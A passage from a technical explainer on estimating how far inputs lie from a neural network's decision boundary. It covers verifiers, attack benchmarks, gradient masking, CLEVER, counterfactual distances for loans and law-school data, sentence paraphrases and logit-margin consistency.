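| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| VGG16 for ImageNet | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

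Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks, which each have 300 hidden units. Some of the original checks took days or never finished, but every check now finishes within about two minutes.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its tests change only a single pixel. The transformers are tiny by comparison and much harder to verify, partly because their attention layers use more complicated operations than ReLU. Another tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer tests. The organisers accepted these claims, but the test set excludes most images with known adversarial examples, so a false proof would have been hard to detect.

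The percentages don't describe typical images either, because the designers of several test sets removed the easiest cases. A separate experiment in the same report used complete test sets, running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six networks, at a fixed l-infinity radius and with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks (5%), ranging from 1.3% to 14.3% by network. All six networks had undergone certified training, which makes proofs easier, so the verifier would probably time out more often on ordinary networks of the same size.

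Each of these checks covers only one radius. Six bisection steps at up to 1,000 seconds each could take 100 minutes per image, and the last steps would be the most likely to time out. For most image classifiers, certifying one chosen radius is therefore much more realistic than computing the exact distance.

Even a completed proof depends on the software used. Verifiers and networks both use rounded arithmetic, so different programs may assign different classes to an input extremely close to the boundary. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require verifiers to produce a proof whenever they report that no counterexample exists.

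## How much does the estimate depend on the search method?

Researchers can't compute the exact boundary distance for most image classifiers, so they compare search methods with one another. They run many methods on the same inputs, keep the shortest distance found for each input, and score each method by how far its distances exceed these. Every distance a search finds is an upper bound on the true distance, so the shortest is the closest to it.

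### Scoring a search against the best distances found

The score starts from the robustness-perturbation curve, which shows how accuracy falls as the permitted change grows. Let d(x) be the distance that a method found for input x, measured from the true label, so it is 0 for inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. The curve is

ρ(ε) = share of inputs with d(x) > ε.

At ε = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy. A better search finds shorter distances and so produces a lower curve. The shortest distances from all the methods together give the lowest curve, which Scionis and colleagues call the attack frontier. Let E be the point where this lowest curve reaches zero, and let A be the area under a curve between 0 and E. The Attack Optimality Index of a method is

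(ρ(0)·E − A_method) / (ρ(0)·E − A_frontier).

A method scores 100% if its curve matches the frontier, and 0% if it finds nothing closer than E. Suppose two methods search from three correctly classified inputs:

| Input | Method A | Method B | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Here E is 0.8 and ρ(0) is 1. The area under each curve is the average of its distances, with any distance above 0.8 counted as 0.8. The areas are 0.533 for A, 0.567 for B and 0.5 for the frontier, so A scores 0.267/0.3, or 89%, and B scores 0.233/0.3, or 78%. B scores lower even though it found the shortest distance for two of the three inputs, because its error on input 1 is twice A's error on input 2, and A's error on input 3 lies beyond E and doesn't count.

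The index depends on which methods are in the pool. If we add a method C that finds distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, E becomes 0.6, C scores 100%, and A drops from 89% to 57% although its distances haven't changed. A fourth method could lower C's score in the same way, so a perfect score doesn't prove that a search found the true minimum. The index also can't detect an error that the whole pool shares, because doubling every distance in the table would leave the scores unchanged.

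We also can't infer much from a high score about how accurate the distance is for any particular input. A method could score 99% because all its distances are slightly too long, or because it is exact for nearly every input and fails completely on a few.

### One method, several implementations

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) introduced the index in *AttackBench* under the name "optimality". They collected 102 implementations of about 20 attacks from public software libraries and the inventors' own code. They ran the implementations on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a selection of them on four ImageNet networks, with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

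No method averaged 100% for any norm. For l2 on CIFAR-10, DDN was among the best at 92.9%, while two implementations of DeepFool scored 41% and 32%. Cinà and colleagues also found large differences between implementations of the same method. For l1 on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%, but the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored 26%.

The cause was the default number of starting points. APGD searches within a fixed radius, so Cinà and colleagues ran it at a series of radii to find the smallest one that worked. The original code starts once at each radius, while the Toolbox version starts from five random points. The extra starts used up the 2,000 passes before the search could reach smaller radii.

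On ImageNet with the l2 norm, the original APGD code scored 36.2% and a version in another library scored 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues observed that the two used different loss functions by default, cross-entropy in the original and a ratio of logit differences in the other.

AttackBench found programming errors that made some attacks crash. Other implementations return the last perturbation they tried, even if an earlier one was shorter. AttackBench monitors each run and scores these implementations on the shortest successful perturbation they tried, so someone who runs the same code directly may get a longer distance.

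The limit on passes forced Cinà and colleagues to run the Carlini-Wagner search for far fewer steps than usual. Its scores therefore measure how well it does with limited computation, and it could do much better with more.

### What a combination of searches adds

Since no single method is best for every input, Scionis and colleagues combined solvers from a pool of seven: DDN, FMN, APGDmin, two primal-dual methods, an augmented Lagrangian method, and σ-zero, which minimises the number of changed features. They tested 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, on 1,000 images each. They built combinations for budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, using 17 of the models to decide how to divide the passes among solvers, restarts and targeted runs, and the other 13 to test the result.

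The comparison was with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence at one radius: two versions of APGD, FAB, and Square, a random search that uses no gradients. The table gives the average Attack Optimality Index over the 13 test models. AutoAttack's average was calculated from its scores on the individual models.

| Norm | AutoAttack | 4,000 passes | 12,000 passes | Models where 12,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack |
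|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 |
| l2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 |
| l-infinity | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 |

Most of these gaps are small. The widest is for one ImageNet model in l2, where AutoAttack scored 93.67% and the largest combination scored 98.42%. At a radius of 3, the usual one for this test, AutoAttack left 20.3% of the images correctly classified, the 4,000-pass combination left 16.8%, and the largest combination left 15.5%. AutoAttack therefore failed to find an existing misclassification within the radius for at least 48 of the 1,000 images.

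The index somewhat favours the combinations, because the frontier comes from the same solvers they use and AutoAttack isn't in the pool. AutoAttack also doesn't return a distance for each image, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten radii and drew straight lines between the results to approximate its curve. Comparing accuracy at a single radius avoids both problems, and the combinations' advantage is less consistent on that measure. At the usual radii, the 12,000-pass combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models in l2 and 10 in l1, but on only 5 in l-infinity, where AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

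The choice of radius also changes which model looks more robust. At an l2 radius of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 model kept an accuracy of 70% and another kept 59%, but the second overtakes the first at a larger radius. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 models at different l2 radii, 17 moved by at least five places. In l-infinity, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places.

To avoid choosing a radius, they also rank models by the area under the whole curve. They divide this area by that of an imaginary model whose distance for each image is the longest among the models compared. The two CIFAR-10 models score almost the same, 59.5% and 60.4%. But this measure averages over all radii, and someone who cares only about small changes would still prefer the first model.

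### When the gradient misleads every search

Every solver in this pool follows gradients, so all of them can fail together. Gradient masking makes a network's gradients uninformative, so gradient-guided searches miss nearby boundary points. They then overestimate the distance to the boundary, and the network looks more robust than it is. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't faithfully evaluate such networks.

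The problem became prominent in 2018, when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), they report that seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and they developed attacks to get around the masking. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, distinguishes three ways in which a defence can cause it:

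- An operation with no usable gradient, such as rounding, interrupts the calculation.
- Randomness in the network or in its treatment of the input makes the gradient vary from one evaluation to the next.
- Repeated evaluations, each feeding into the next, make the gradient explode or shrink towards zero.

Masking can also be accidental, and its extent varies. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes measuring that extent instead of classifying networks as masked or unmasked.

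One sign of gradient masking is that a search without gradients succeeds where a gradient-guided search fails. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats this as strong evidence of masking, since access to the gradient should only help. The gradient-free search must be a good one, such as HopSkipJumpAttack, because searching along random lines overestimates the distance so badly that it would rarely expose the problem. Researchers often check for five characteristic signs of masking, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that these signs don't cover every case, so their absence can't rule masking out.

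### The dispute over CLEVER

CLEVER was an attempt to escape this dependence on searches. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from the Lipschitz bound f(x)/L, where L is the steepest slope within a radius R of the input, but they estimate L from samples:

1. Choose 1,024 random points within R of the input, calculate the dual norm of the gradient of f at each, and keep the largest value.
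2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a finite upper limit, and the fitted limit is the estimate of L.

The CLEVER score is the smaller of f(x)/L and R.

Weng and colleagues' own results show that the score isn't always a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. They compared it with l2 distances from the Carlini-Wagner search on three ImageNet networks. On Inception-v3, the score exceeded the length of a successful perturbation for 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the target class, although they say the excess was fairly small. On the other two networks, this happened for at most 4% of the images.

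Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network. The function rounds each feature to one of about 256 levels, which hardly alters the image or the predictions. But the output is flat between steps, so the gradient is zero at almost every point. CLEVER samples only zero gradients, estimates the Lipschitz constant L as zero, and returns the highest possible score.

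A staircase has jumps, and CLEVER is meant only for functions whose steepest slope is finite. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a very steep ramp, which has a finite slope but is so narrow that samples almost never land on it. If the ramps take up a trillionth of each feature's range, then with 3,072 features and 512,000 samples, the chance that even one value lands on a ramp is about 0.2%. He adds that CLEVER gives no warning when the samples miss the ramps, so a user with a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

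Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that they designed CLEVER for people who can inspect the whole network. Such a user can see the staircase and replace its gradient with that of a smooth function. Because rounding barely changes the input, Weng and colleagues choose the function that returns its input unchanged, and so use the network's gradient at the rounded point.

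They tested this on an ImageNet network with rounding to eight levels per colour and with JPEG compression, both of which mask gradients. For randomly chosen target classes, the average score was 0.356 without a transformation, 0.262 with rounding and 0.278 with compression, so the masking no longer inflated the score. But they reported no separate search distances for the transformed networks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lower scores are accurate.

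The reply handles the staircase when the user knows it is there, and Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might work in that case. The estimate still comes from sampling, so it isn't a proof, and users get no warning if they haven't noticed the masking.

The estimate of L can be wrong even without deliberate masking. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, calculated the exact steepest slope for small networks. On networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, CLEVER's estimate of L averaged 37% too low, which makes f(x)/L about 59% too large. On synthetic data, its estimate of L averaged 28% too high. For the digits, taking the largest gradient from randomly chosen points gave an estimate 42% too low, so the distribution CLEVER fits helped only a little.

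In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022), CLEVER's average error was about 1%. But during one network's training, CLEVER's estimate jumped to 127 at one point and stayed below 4 at every other. A method with guaranteed error limits showed that the 127 was wrong, and the error could not have been detected without such a method.

### Pixel limits, steps, seeds and rounding

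The distance can also depend on less visible choices, such as whether the perturbed input has to be valid. For example, an input at (0.9, 0.5) might have a flat boundary that a perturbation δ reaches when 0.8δ₁ + 0.6δ₂ = 0.25. The nearest boundary point is (1.1, 0.65), at an l2 distance of 0.25. If features can't exceed 1, the nearest valid boundary point is about (1, 0.78), at a distance of 0.30. Both distances are correct, but only the second requires a valid input.

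Digital images also store pixel values as whole numbers, usually from 0 to 255, while most searches allow any value in between. An l2 change of 0.1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by 0.46 on the 0-to-255 scale, so saving the result as an ordinary image file would round every value back to the original.

If the search keeps its best result and the rest of the run stays the same, extra steps cannot lengthen the estimated distance. But the number of steps often determines how quickly the step size shrinks, so a run of 1,000 steps may follow a different path from the start and end with a larger estimate than a run of 100. Random starting points also make the estimate vary, and comparing two estimates is fair only if both searches had the same number of attempts.

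Numerical precision also affects the estimate. Rounding can change the predicted class very close to the boundary, and farther away it can reduce the gradient to zero. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, a two-class probability rounds to exactly 1 once the logit margin exceeds about 17, and the gradient calculated from it is then zero. Goodfellow cites this kind of saturation as a natural cause of gradient masking. Weng and colleagues point out that CLEVER avoids saturation in the final layer by using logits, and using them helps a search for the same reason.

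### Reporting the distance for one input

For another person to reproduce the distance for a single input, a report has to state:

- the exact input, the trained network, and any resizing or rescaling before classification;
- the norm and the scale of the features, since a distance of 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1 becomes 127.5 on a scale of 0 to 255;
- whether the distance is from the true or the predicted label, and whether any other class counts or only a chosen one;
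- the permitted range of each feature, and whether the perturbed values were rounded;
- the search method, the library and its version, the loss function, and every setting that differs from the default;
- the number of steps and restarts, the random seeds, and whether the result is the shortest perturbation found or the last;
- the numerical precision and the hardware;
- whether the number is an upper bound, a certified radius, or an estimate that is neither.

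Scionis and colleagues keep features between 0 and 1 and use each solver's default settings, except for one change for l0. They use seed 42 for the first run and seeds 43 to 47 for the restarts.

Even with all these details, small differences in software or hardware can make a repeated search take different steps. The report should therefore include the perturbed input itself, at full precision. Anyone with the network can then measure its distance from the original and confirm the upper bound with a single evaluation, without repeating the search.

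## Which changes to the input should count?

Even an exact boundary distance depends on how we measure changes and which ones we permit. The pixels of an image share one scale, so we mostly need to choose a norm. A loan application mixes dollars with years and may include features that the applicant can't change, while a sentence has no numerical scale.

### Changing the unit of one feature

Suppose a lender approves a loan when the score

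f = income + 4 × (years in current job) − 60

is positive, with income in thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and two years in the job scores 40 + 8 − 60 = −12, so the lender rejects the application. Either $12,000 more income or three more years in the job would bring the score to zero. Which of these changes is shorter depends on the unit of income:

| Unit of income | Length of income change | Length of job change | Shortest l2 change |
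|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 12,000 | 3 | less than one cent and 3 years |
| $1,000 | 12 | 3 | $706 and 2.8 years |
| $10,000 | 1.2 | 3 | $10,345 and 0.4 years |

The lender's rule and the applicant are the same in every row. Measuring income in a larger unit makes the same raise a smaller number, so the smallest change that leads to approval shifts from more years in the job to a higher income.

### Dividing by the spread of each feature

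A common solution is to divide each change by how much that feature usually varies. Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, recommend this for counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to a person's data that would have led to a different decision. Their distance is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k. To calculate it, take the median of the feature, then the median distance of all the values from that median. For incomes of 20, 30, 40, 60 and 200 thousand dollars, the median is 40 and the MAD is 20. The standard deviation is 66, mostly because of the one very large income.

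Each term in the sum is a ratio, so the units cancel. If the MAD is $15,000 for income and two years for time in the job, the applicant's two options have lengths of 0.8 and 1.5, and raising income is the shorter route in any currency. But the result now depends on the comparison group. Among applicants with similar incomes, the MAD might be only $6,000. The raise would then have a length of 2, and the extra years would be the shorter route. The formula also fails when more than half the group has the same value for a feature, because the MAD is then zero.

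Wachter and colleagues use a penalty and random restarts to search for the nearest counterfactual, much as Carlini and Wagner do for adversarial examples. Wachter's group suggests offering the other local minima as alternative explanations.

They compared three distances on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their LSAT entrance exam score and their race. The search looked for the smallest change that would give a student an average predicted grade. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3:

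| Distance | New grade average | New LSAT score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared l2, unscaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared l2, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| l1, scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

Grade averages cover a much narrower range of numbers than LSAT scores, so the unscaled search treats a huge change in grades as a short one and arrives at an impossible 8.4. Scaling fixes this. The l1 version also leaves the grade average alone, which makes the explanation simpler. (The printed formula for the second row divides the squared change by the standard deviation instead of its square, so that distance still depends partly on the units.)

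### Features that cannot change

The law school data record race as 0 for white and 1 for Black. At first, the search treated race as an ordinary number and returned meaningless values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran it once with race set to 0 and once with race set to 1, and kept the result closer to the original input. For both Black students in their examples, that result changed the student's race to white.

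A nearest counterfactual that changes the student's race is useful to an auditor because it shows that the prediction depends on race. Race may still matter when the nearest counterfactual leaves it unchanged. The student can't act on a change of race, so a search for useful advice has to hold fixed race and every other feature outside the student's control. Otherwise, the student may seem close to a different result that no available action could produce.

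Holding features fixed can lengthen the distance but never shorten it, since it removes possible changes. In the linear formula, holding features fixed means leaving their weights out of the norm in the denominator. If the loan applicant can't change the number of years in the job, the l2 distance, with income measured in thousands, rises from 2.9 to 12.

Which features we should hold fixed depends on the purpose of the search. To find out whether a typing error could have caused the rejection, we should let the years in the job vary, since someone may have entered 2 instead of 5. Wachter and colleagues cite this kind of check as one reason to treat features as independent, because errors in different features are often unrelated.

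In practice, changing one input often changes others. If the applicant has to change jobs to earn more, the years in the job fall from two to zero, and the raise needed for approval grows from $12,000 to $20,000. A causal model could account for this, but Wachter and colleagues argue that such models are hard to build and to explain to the people affected.

### The nearest plausible boundary point

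The nearest boundary point may be an input that would never occur in practice. Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", but say a counterfactual should be realistic as well as close. In MNIST, for example, the border pixels are zero in every training image, so a boundary point that changes them doesn't resemble any digit in the data.

If M is the set of plausible inputs, the nearest plausible boundary point minimises ‖δ‖ with the extra condition that x + δ is in M. Suppose two sensors measure the same temperature and always agree, and a classifier has the score gap f = 5x₁ − 4x₂ − 1. Whenever the readings are equal, f = x₁ − 1, so the classifier in effect checks whether the temperature is above 1. At the input (3, 3), the two distances are very different:

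- The nearest boundary point is (2.76, 3.20), at an l2 distance of 0.31, but the sensors disagree there.
- The nearest boundary point with equal readings is (1, 1), at a distance of 2.83.

The shorter distance matters if a sensor could fail or someone could tamper with it. The longer one measures how far the temperature itself would have to fall. For photographs, nobody has an exact description of the set of plausible images, so a search has to approximate it.

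### Constrained margins

Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2024), in *Input Margins Can Predict Generalization Too*, approximate the plausible changes with principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the training data vary most. Their search considers only points of the form

x + β₁p₁ + … + βₘpₘ,

where p₁ to pₘ are the first m components. If the rows of a matrix P contain these components, the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary between classes i and j becomes

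(fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)) / ‖P(∇fᵢ(x) − ∇fⱼ(x))‖₂.

In the sensor example, the first component is the diagonal on which the readings are equal, and the formula gives the plausible distance of 2.83. For curved boundaries, Mouton and colleagues repeated the step, as in DeepFool, and kept every feature within its range in the dataset. They used three to eight components, depending on the dataset, so the search excluded almost all directions in the input space.

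Mouton and colleagues wanted to predict which networks would be most accurate on new images. They used 550 image classifiers, in eight groups, from a 2020 competition. All the classifiers fitted their training data almost equally well, so training performance could not distinguish them. For each network, they averaged the margins of up to 5,000 correctly classified training images, then compared the ranking by average margin with the ranking by test accuracy. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, the share of network pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

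| Where they measured the margin | Average correlation | Range over the eight groups |
|---|---|---|
| Input, constrained | 0.66 | 0.23 to 0.87 |
| First hidden layer | 0.51 | −0.07 to 0.80 |
| All hidden layers | 0.42 | 0.13 to 0.83 |
| Input, unconstrained | 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.68 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.66 means that the margins put 83% of pairs in the right order, and 0.24 means 62%. The constrained margin also beat both hidden-layer versions, which measure distance inside the network, in six of the eight groups.

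In two of the groups, Mouton and colleagues also repeated the measurement with ten components at a time, starting with those along which the data vary most. The correlation fell for later components and eventually became negative, which suggests that the choice of directions matters, not just their small number.

The method assumes that directions with a lot of variation are also useful for classification. It doesn't use the class labels, so it can miss a small but important difference. If a slight disagreement between the two sensors indicated a fault, a search along the diagonal would never find it. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but saw no evidence of it in their image datasets. They also found that the relationship between margin and accuracy could vary with network depth.

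These results concern averages over thousands of images, so they don't show that a large constrained margin makes a particular prediction more likely to be correct. The constraint also doesn't guarantee a realistic image, because a large enough change along a common direction of variation can still produce an implausible one.

### Can the nearest boundary point explain a prediction?

The nearest point on the decision boundary shows the smallest change to the input that would reach another class, and which class that is. This gives a simple explanation of the prediction, although other changes might also reach that class. For a photograph, the change may look like random noise, which makes the explanation hard for a person to use.

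Changes that look like noise may still be related to the differences between classes. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) found that networks tend to have small margins in directions that help distinguish the classes in the training data, and large margins in other directions. In one experiment, they trained a network on artificial data with 100 features, where only one direction separated the two classes. The median margin was 2.5 in that direction and 102 in a random three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to it.

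One study of real images measured margins separately for low spatial frequencies, which form broad patterns, and high frequencies, which form fine detail. On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. When the low and high frequencies in every image were swapped and new networks were trained on the results, this pattern largely reversed. This is strong evidence that the original pattern came from the data and not from the design of the networks.

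On CIFAR-10, the margins were more even across frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the high frequencies from the training images and trained a new network on them. The new network had much larger margins at those frequencies and classified about 90% of unfiltered test images correctly, only three percentage points below the original network. But the original network classified just 27% of filtered images correctly, so it depended heavily on fine detail that the new network did not need.

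A change that looks like noise to us may alter a feature the network uses. An explanation based on that change can be accurate and still mean nothing to a person. Restricting the search to broad, recognisable changes would make the explanation easier to understand but could hide the network's dependence on fine detail.

### A linear model from pairs of boundary points

A single boundary point also reveals little about the shape of the boundary around it. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, instead approximate the nearby boundary with a linear model, whose weights estimate the influence of each feature. For the lender's rule, such a model would show that one year in the job counts as much as $4,000 of income. The method has three steps:

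1. Add small random changes to the input to create 150 nearby points.
2. From each point, run an adversarial attack to reach another class, then a second attack to return to the original class. The two results form a pair on opposite sides of the boundary.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, to all the pairs.

The widely used method LIME also fits a simple model, but to random points around the input. If the boundary is far away, all those points may belong to the same class and contain little information about where the prediction changes.

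Khadka and colleagues tested four versions of ABLE, each with a different attack, on 18 combinations of dataset and network. They used R², where 1 is a perfect match, to measure how closely each linear model's probabilities matched the network's. The version based on projected gradient descent averaged 0.906, compared with 0.612 for the best competing method and 0.502 for LIME. In 16 of the 18 cases, at least one version of ABLE beat every competitor.

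Khadka and colleagues evaluated each method on points from its own sampling procedure, so some methods may have been tested on harder points than others. The advantage was also much smaller for stability, which they measured by adding slight noise to the input and checking whether the five most important features stayed the same. The average overlap was 0.915 for the same version of ABLE and 0.878 for LIME.

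ABLE's distances also depend on the numbers used to represent categories. Khadka and colleagues convert categories to numbers and then standardise them. If "rent", "own" and "mortgage" become 0, 1 and 2, a change from "rent" to "mortgage" is twice as long as a change from "rent" to "own", only because of the numbering. An attack may also stop at a value such as 1.4, which doesn't correspond to any category.

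### Distances between sentences

A sentence is a sequence of words from a finite vocabulary, so no sentence lies halfway between "profits rose" and "profits fell". A network converts the words to lists of numbers, and we can draw a straight line between two such lists, but the points in between generally correspond to no text. A line search could therefore cross the boundary at a point that matches no actual sentence.

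One alternative is to count the fewest words we must insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into the other. This edit count is easy to check but is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Deleting "not" from "profits did not fall" takes one edit and reverses the meaning, while a good paraphrase may replace every word and keep the meaning.

Another option is to measure distance in an embedding, which represents each sentence as a vector and is meant to place sentences with similar meanings close together. If two vectors have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is c, the distance between them is √(2 − 2c), so a cosine of 0.9 gives a distance of about 0.45. Embedding distance reflects meaning better than an edit count does, but a different embedding model can give a different distance and even a different nearest sentence.

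If we measure distance by the number of edits, we can check every possible change when that number is very small. A text of 20 tokens (words or parts of words), with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, has 610,420 possible single-token replacements. If we test them all and none changes the predicted class, we have proved that no single replacement can change it. With two replacements there are about 177 billion possibilities, so checking them all is rarely practical.

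Searches for paraphrases usually test a much smaller set. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, compare the best result from such a set with the minimum in a continuous model. Their model treats the wording near a sentence as if it could vary smoothly, and measures the size of a change in a separate embedding. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is then approximately

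Z = γ / √Σ,

where γ is the distance to the boundary in the classifier's own internal representation, and √Σ is the greatest movement towards that boundary per unit of embedding distance. Like the first-order estimate for images, Z is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The minimum may also lie at a point that matches no real sentence.

A finite search avoids that problem because each candidate is real text. As with images, any candidate that changes the class gives an upper bound on the distance, but a failed search rules out only the candidates it tested.

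Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested both approaches on FinBERT, a classifier of sentiment in financial text, using 185 sentences with a median of 35 paraphrases each. Within the largest embedding distance they considered, the continuous model predicted a class change for about 97% of the sentences. The paraphrases changed the class for about 39% of the sentences, and for only 11% when the search used four candidates per sentence. The results differed because the candidates covered few of the relevant directions and the linear approximation overestimated how easily the prediction would change.

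Z was more useful for ranking sentences than for measuring distance. It was always shorter than the distance to the nearest class-changing paraphrase found, but the rank correlation between the two was 0.58. (This correlation covers 184 sentences with a class-changing paraphrase, which is hard to reconcile with the 39% unless many of those paraphrases lay beyond the largest distance considered.)

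A denser set of candidates would make a failed search stronger evidence of robustness, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the continuous model. One of the settings that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari used has 32 dimensions, so halving the gaps between candidates would take about four billion times as many.

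## Can a score inside the network replace the search?

An accurate search for the boundary takes hundreds or thousands of evaluations per input, which is too slow for a system that has to estimate the robustness of each prediction as it makes it. If a quantity the network already computes ranked inputs by boundary distance, it could replace the search with almost no extra computation. The logit margin, which comes from the class scores, ranks them fairly well in many adversarially trained networks, but it isn't guaranteed to.

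### Distance in the last hidden layer

Each layer of a network converts the numbers from the layer before into a new list of numbers. Let z = h(x) be the list in the last hidden layer, which we can call the representation of x. The final layer computes each class score as a linear function of it:

f_k(x) = w_k·z + b_k.

The boundary between any two classes is therefore a flat hyperplane in the space of representations, however curved it is in the space of inputs. The formula for a linear classifier gives the exact distance from z to the boundary between the predicted class i and a rival j:

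(f_i(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖w_i − w_j‖_q.

The smallest of these values over all rivals is the hidden-layer distance, and computing it takes a single evaluation of the network. Earlier layers have no such formula, because the layers after them aren't linear. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) defines a margin at any layer, but has to use the first-order estimate to calculate it.

If all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart, the denominator is the same for every rival, and the logit margin is the hidden-layer distance multiplied by a constant. In trained networks, the pairs are only approximately equally far apart. Ngnawé and colleagues tested both quantities on 26 networks and found that their rank correlations with boundary distance differed by at most 0.04. The simpler logit margin is therefore usually good enough.

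Hidden-layer distances have no fixed scale. If we double every number in z and halve the final weights, all the scores stay the same but the hidden-layer distance doubles. *Margin-Based Regularization and Selective Sampling in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) trains networks to have large margins in this layer. It divides the distances by the length of the longest representation in each batch so that training can't increase them just by scaling up the representations.

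A more serious problem is that the earlier layers may stretch some directions more than others. Suppose an input has two features and the hidden layer multiplies the second by 10, so z = (x₁, 10x₂). The three classes have scores f_A = 0, f_B = −z₁ and f_C = −z₂, so the network predicts A when both features are positive. The weight difference between A and each other class has length 1, so the logit margin equals the hidden-layer distance.

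| Input | Representation | Logit margin | Boundary distance (l2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = (2, 3) | (2, 30) | 2 | 2 |
| Q = (3, 0.2) | (3, 2) | 2 | 0.2 |
| R = (1, 3) | (1, 30) | 1 | 1 |

P and Q have the same logit margin, but Q is ten times closer to the boundary. R has a smaller logit margin than Q but is five times farther from the boundary.

### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if the logit margin m(x) puts inputs in the same order as the boundary distance d(x). For every pair of inputs,

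d(x₁) ≤ d(x₂) if and only if m(x₁) ≤ m(x₂).

They prove that the logit margin m(x) can replace the distance d(x) for detecting non-robust inputs (those with d(x) ≤ ε for a chosen radius ε) exactly when the network is margin-consistent. In such a network, every radius has a threshold λ such that the non-robust inputs in a given finite set are exactly those with m(x) ≤ λ. One such λ is the logit margin of the non-robust input with the largest boundary distance. Since the inputs have the same order by logit margin as by boundary distance, all the other non-robust inputs have logit margins no larger than λ, and all the robust ones have larger logit margins.

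The converse also holds. If such a threshold exists for every radius, the network is margin-consistent. At a radius of 0.5, for example, Q is non-robust and R is robust, but a threshold high enough to flag Q must be at least 2, so it also flags R. Any pair whose scores are in the wrong order causes the same failure at some radius.

The theorem doesn't give the threshold λ that corresponds to a given ε, so someone still has to find it by measuring the boundary distances of some inputs.

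A limit on the network's slope (a Lipschitz bound) doesn't imply margin consistency. In the example, no score gap between A and a rival changes by more than 10 per unit of distance, so the boundary distance is at least m(x)/10. This gives correct lower bounds of 0.2 for Q and 0.1 for R, but still puts Q and R in the wrong order. A large logit margin guarantees some distance to the boundary, but the boundary can also be far away when the margin is small. *FragileFlow* (2026) proves a similar one-sided result, that if the correct class leads by more than γ, the prediction doesn't change under any change to the input that moves each class score by less than γ/2.

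### How well does the logit margin rank real inputs?

Ngnawé and colleagues measured how close real networks come to margin consistency. They tested 19 networks for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. All had some form of adversarial training, and most came from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. For each network, they used the FAB search to estimate the l-infinity distance from each of the 10,000 test images to the decision boundary, then calculated Kendall's rank correlation between these distances and the logit margins.

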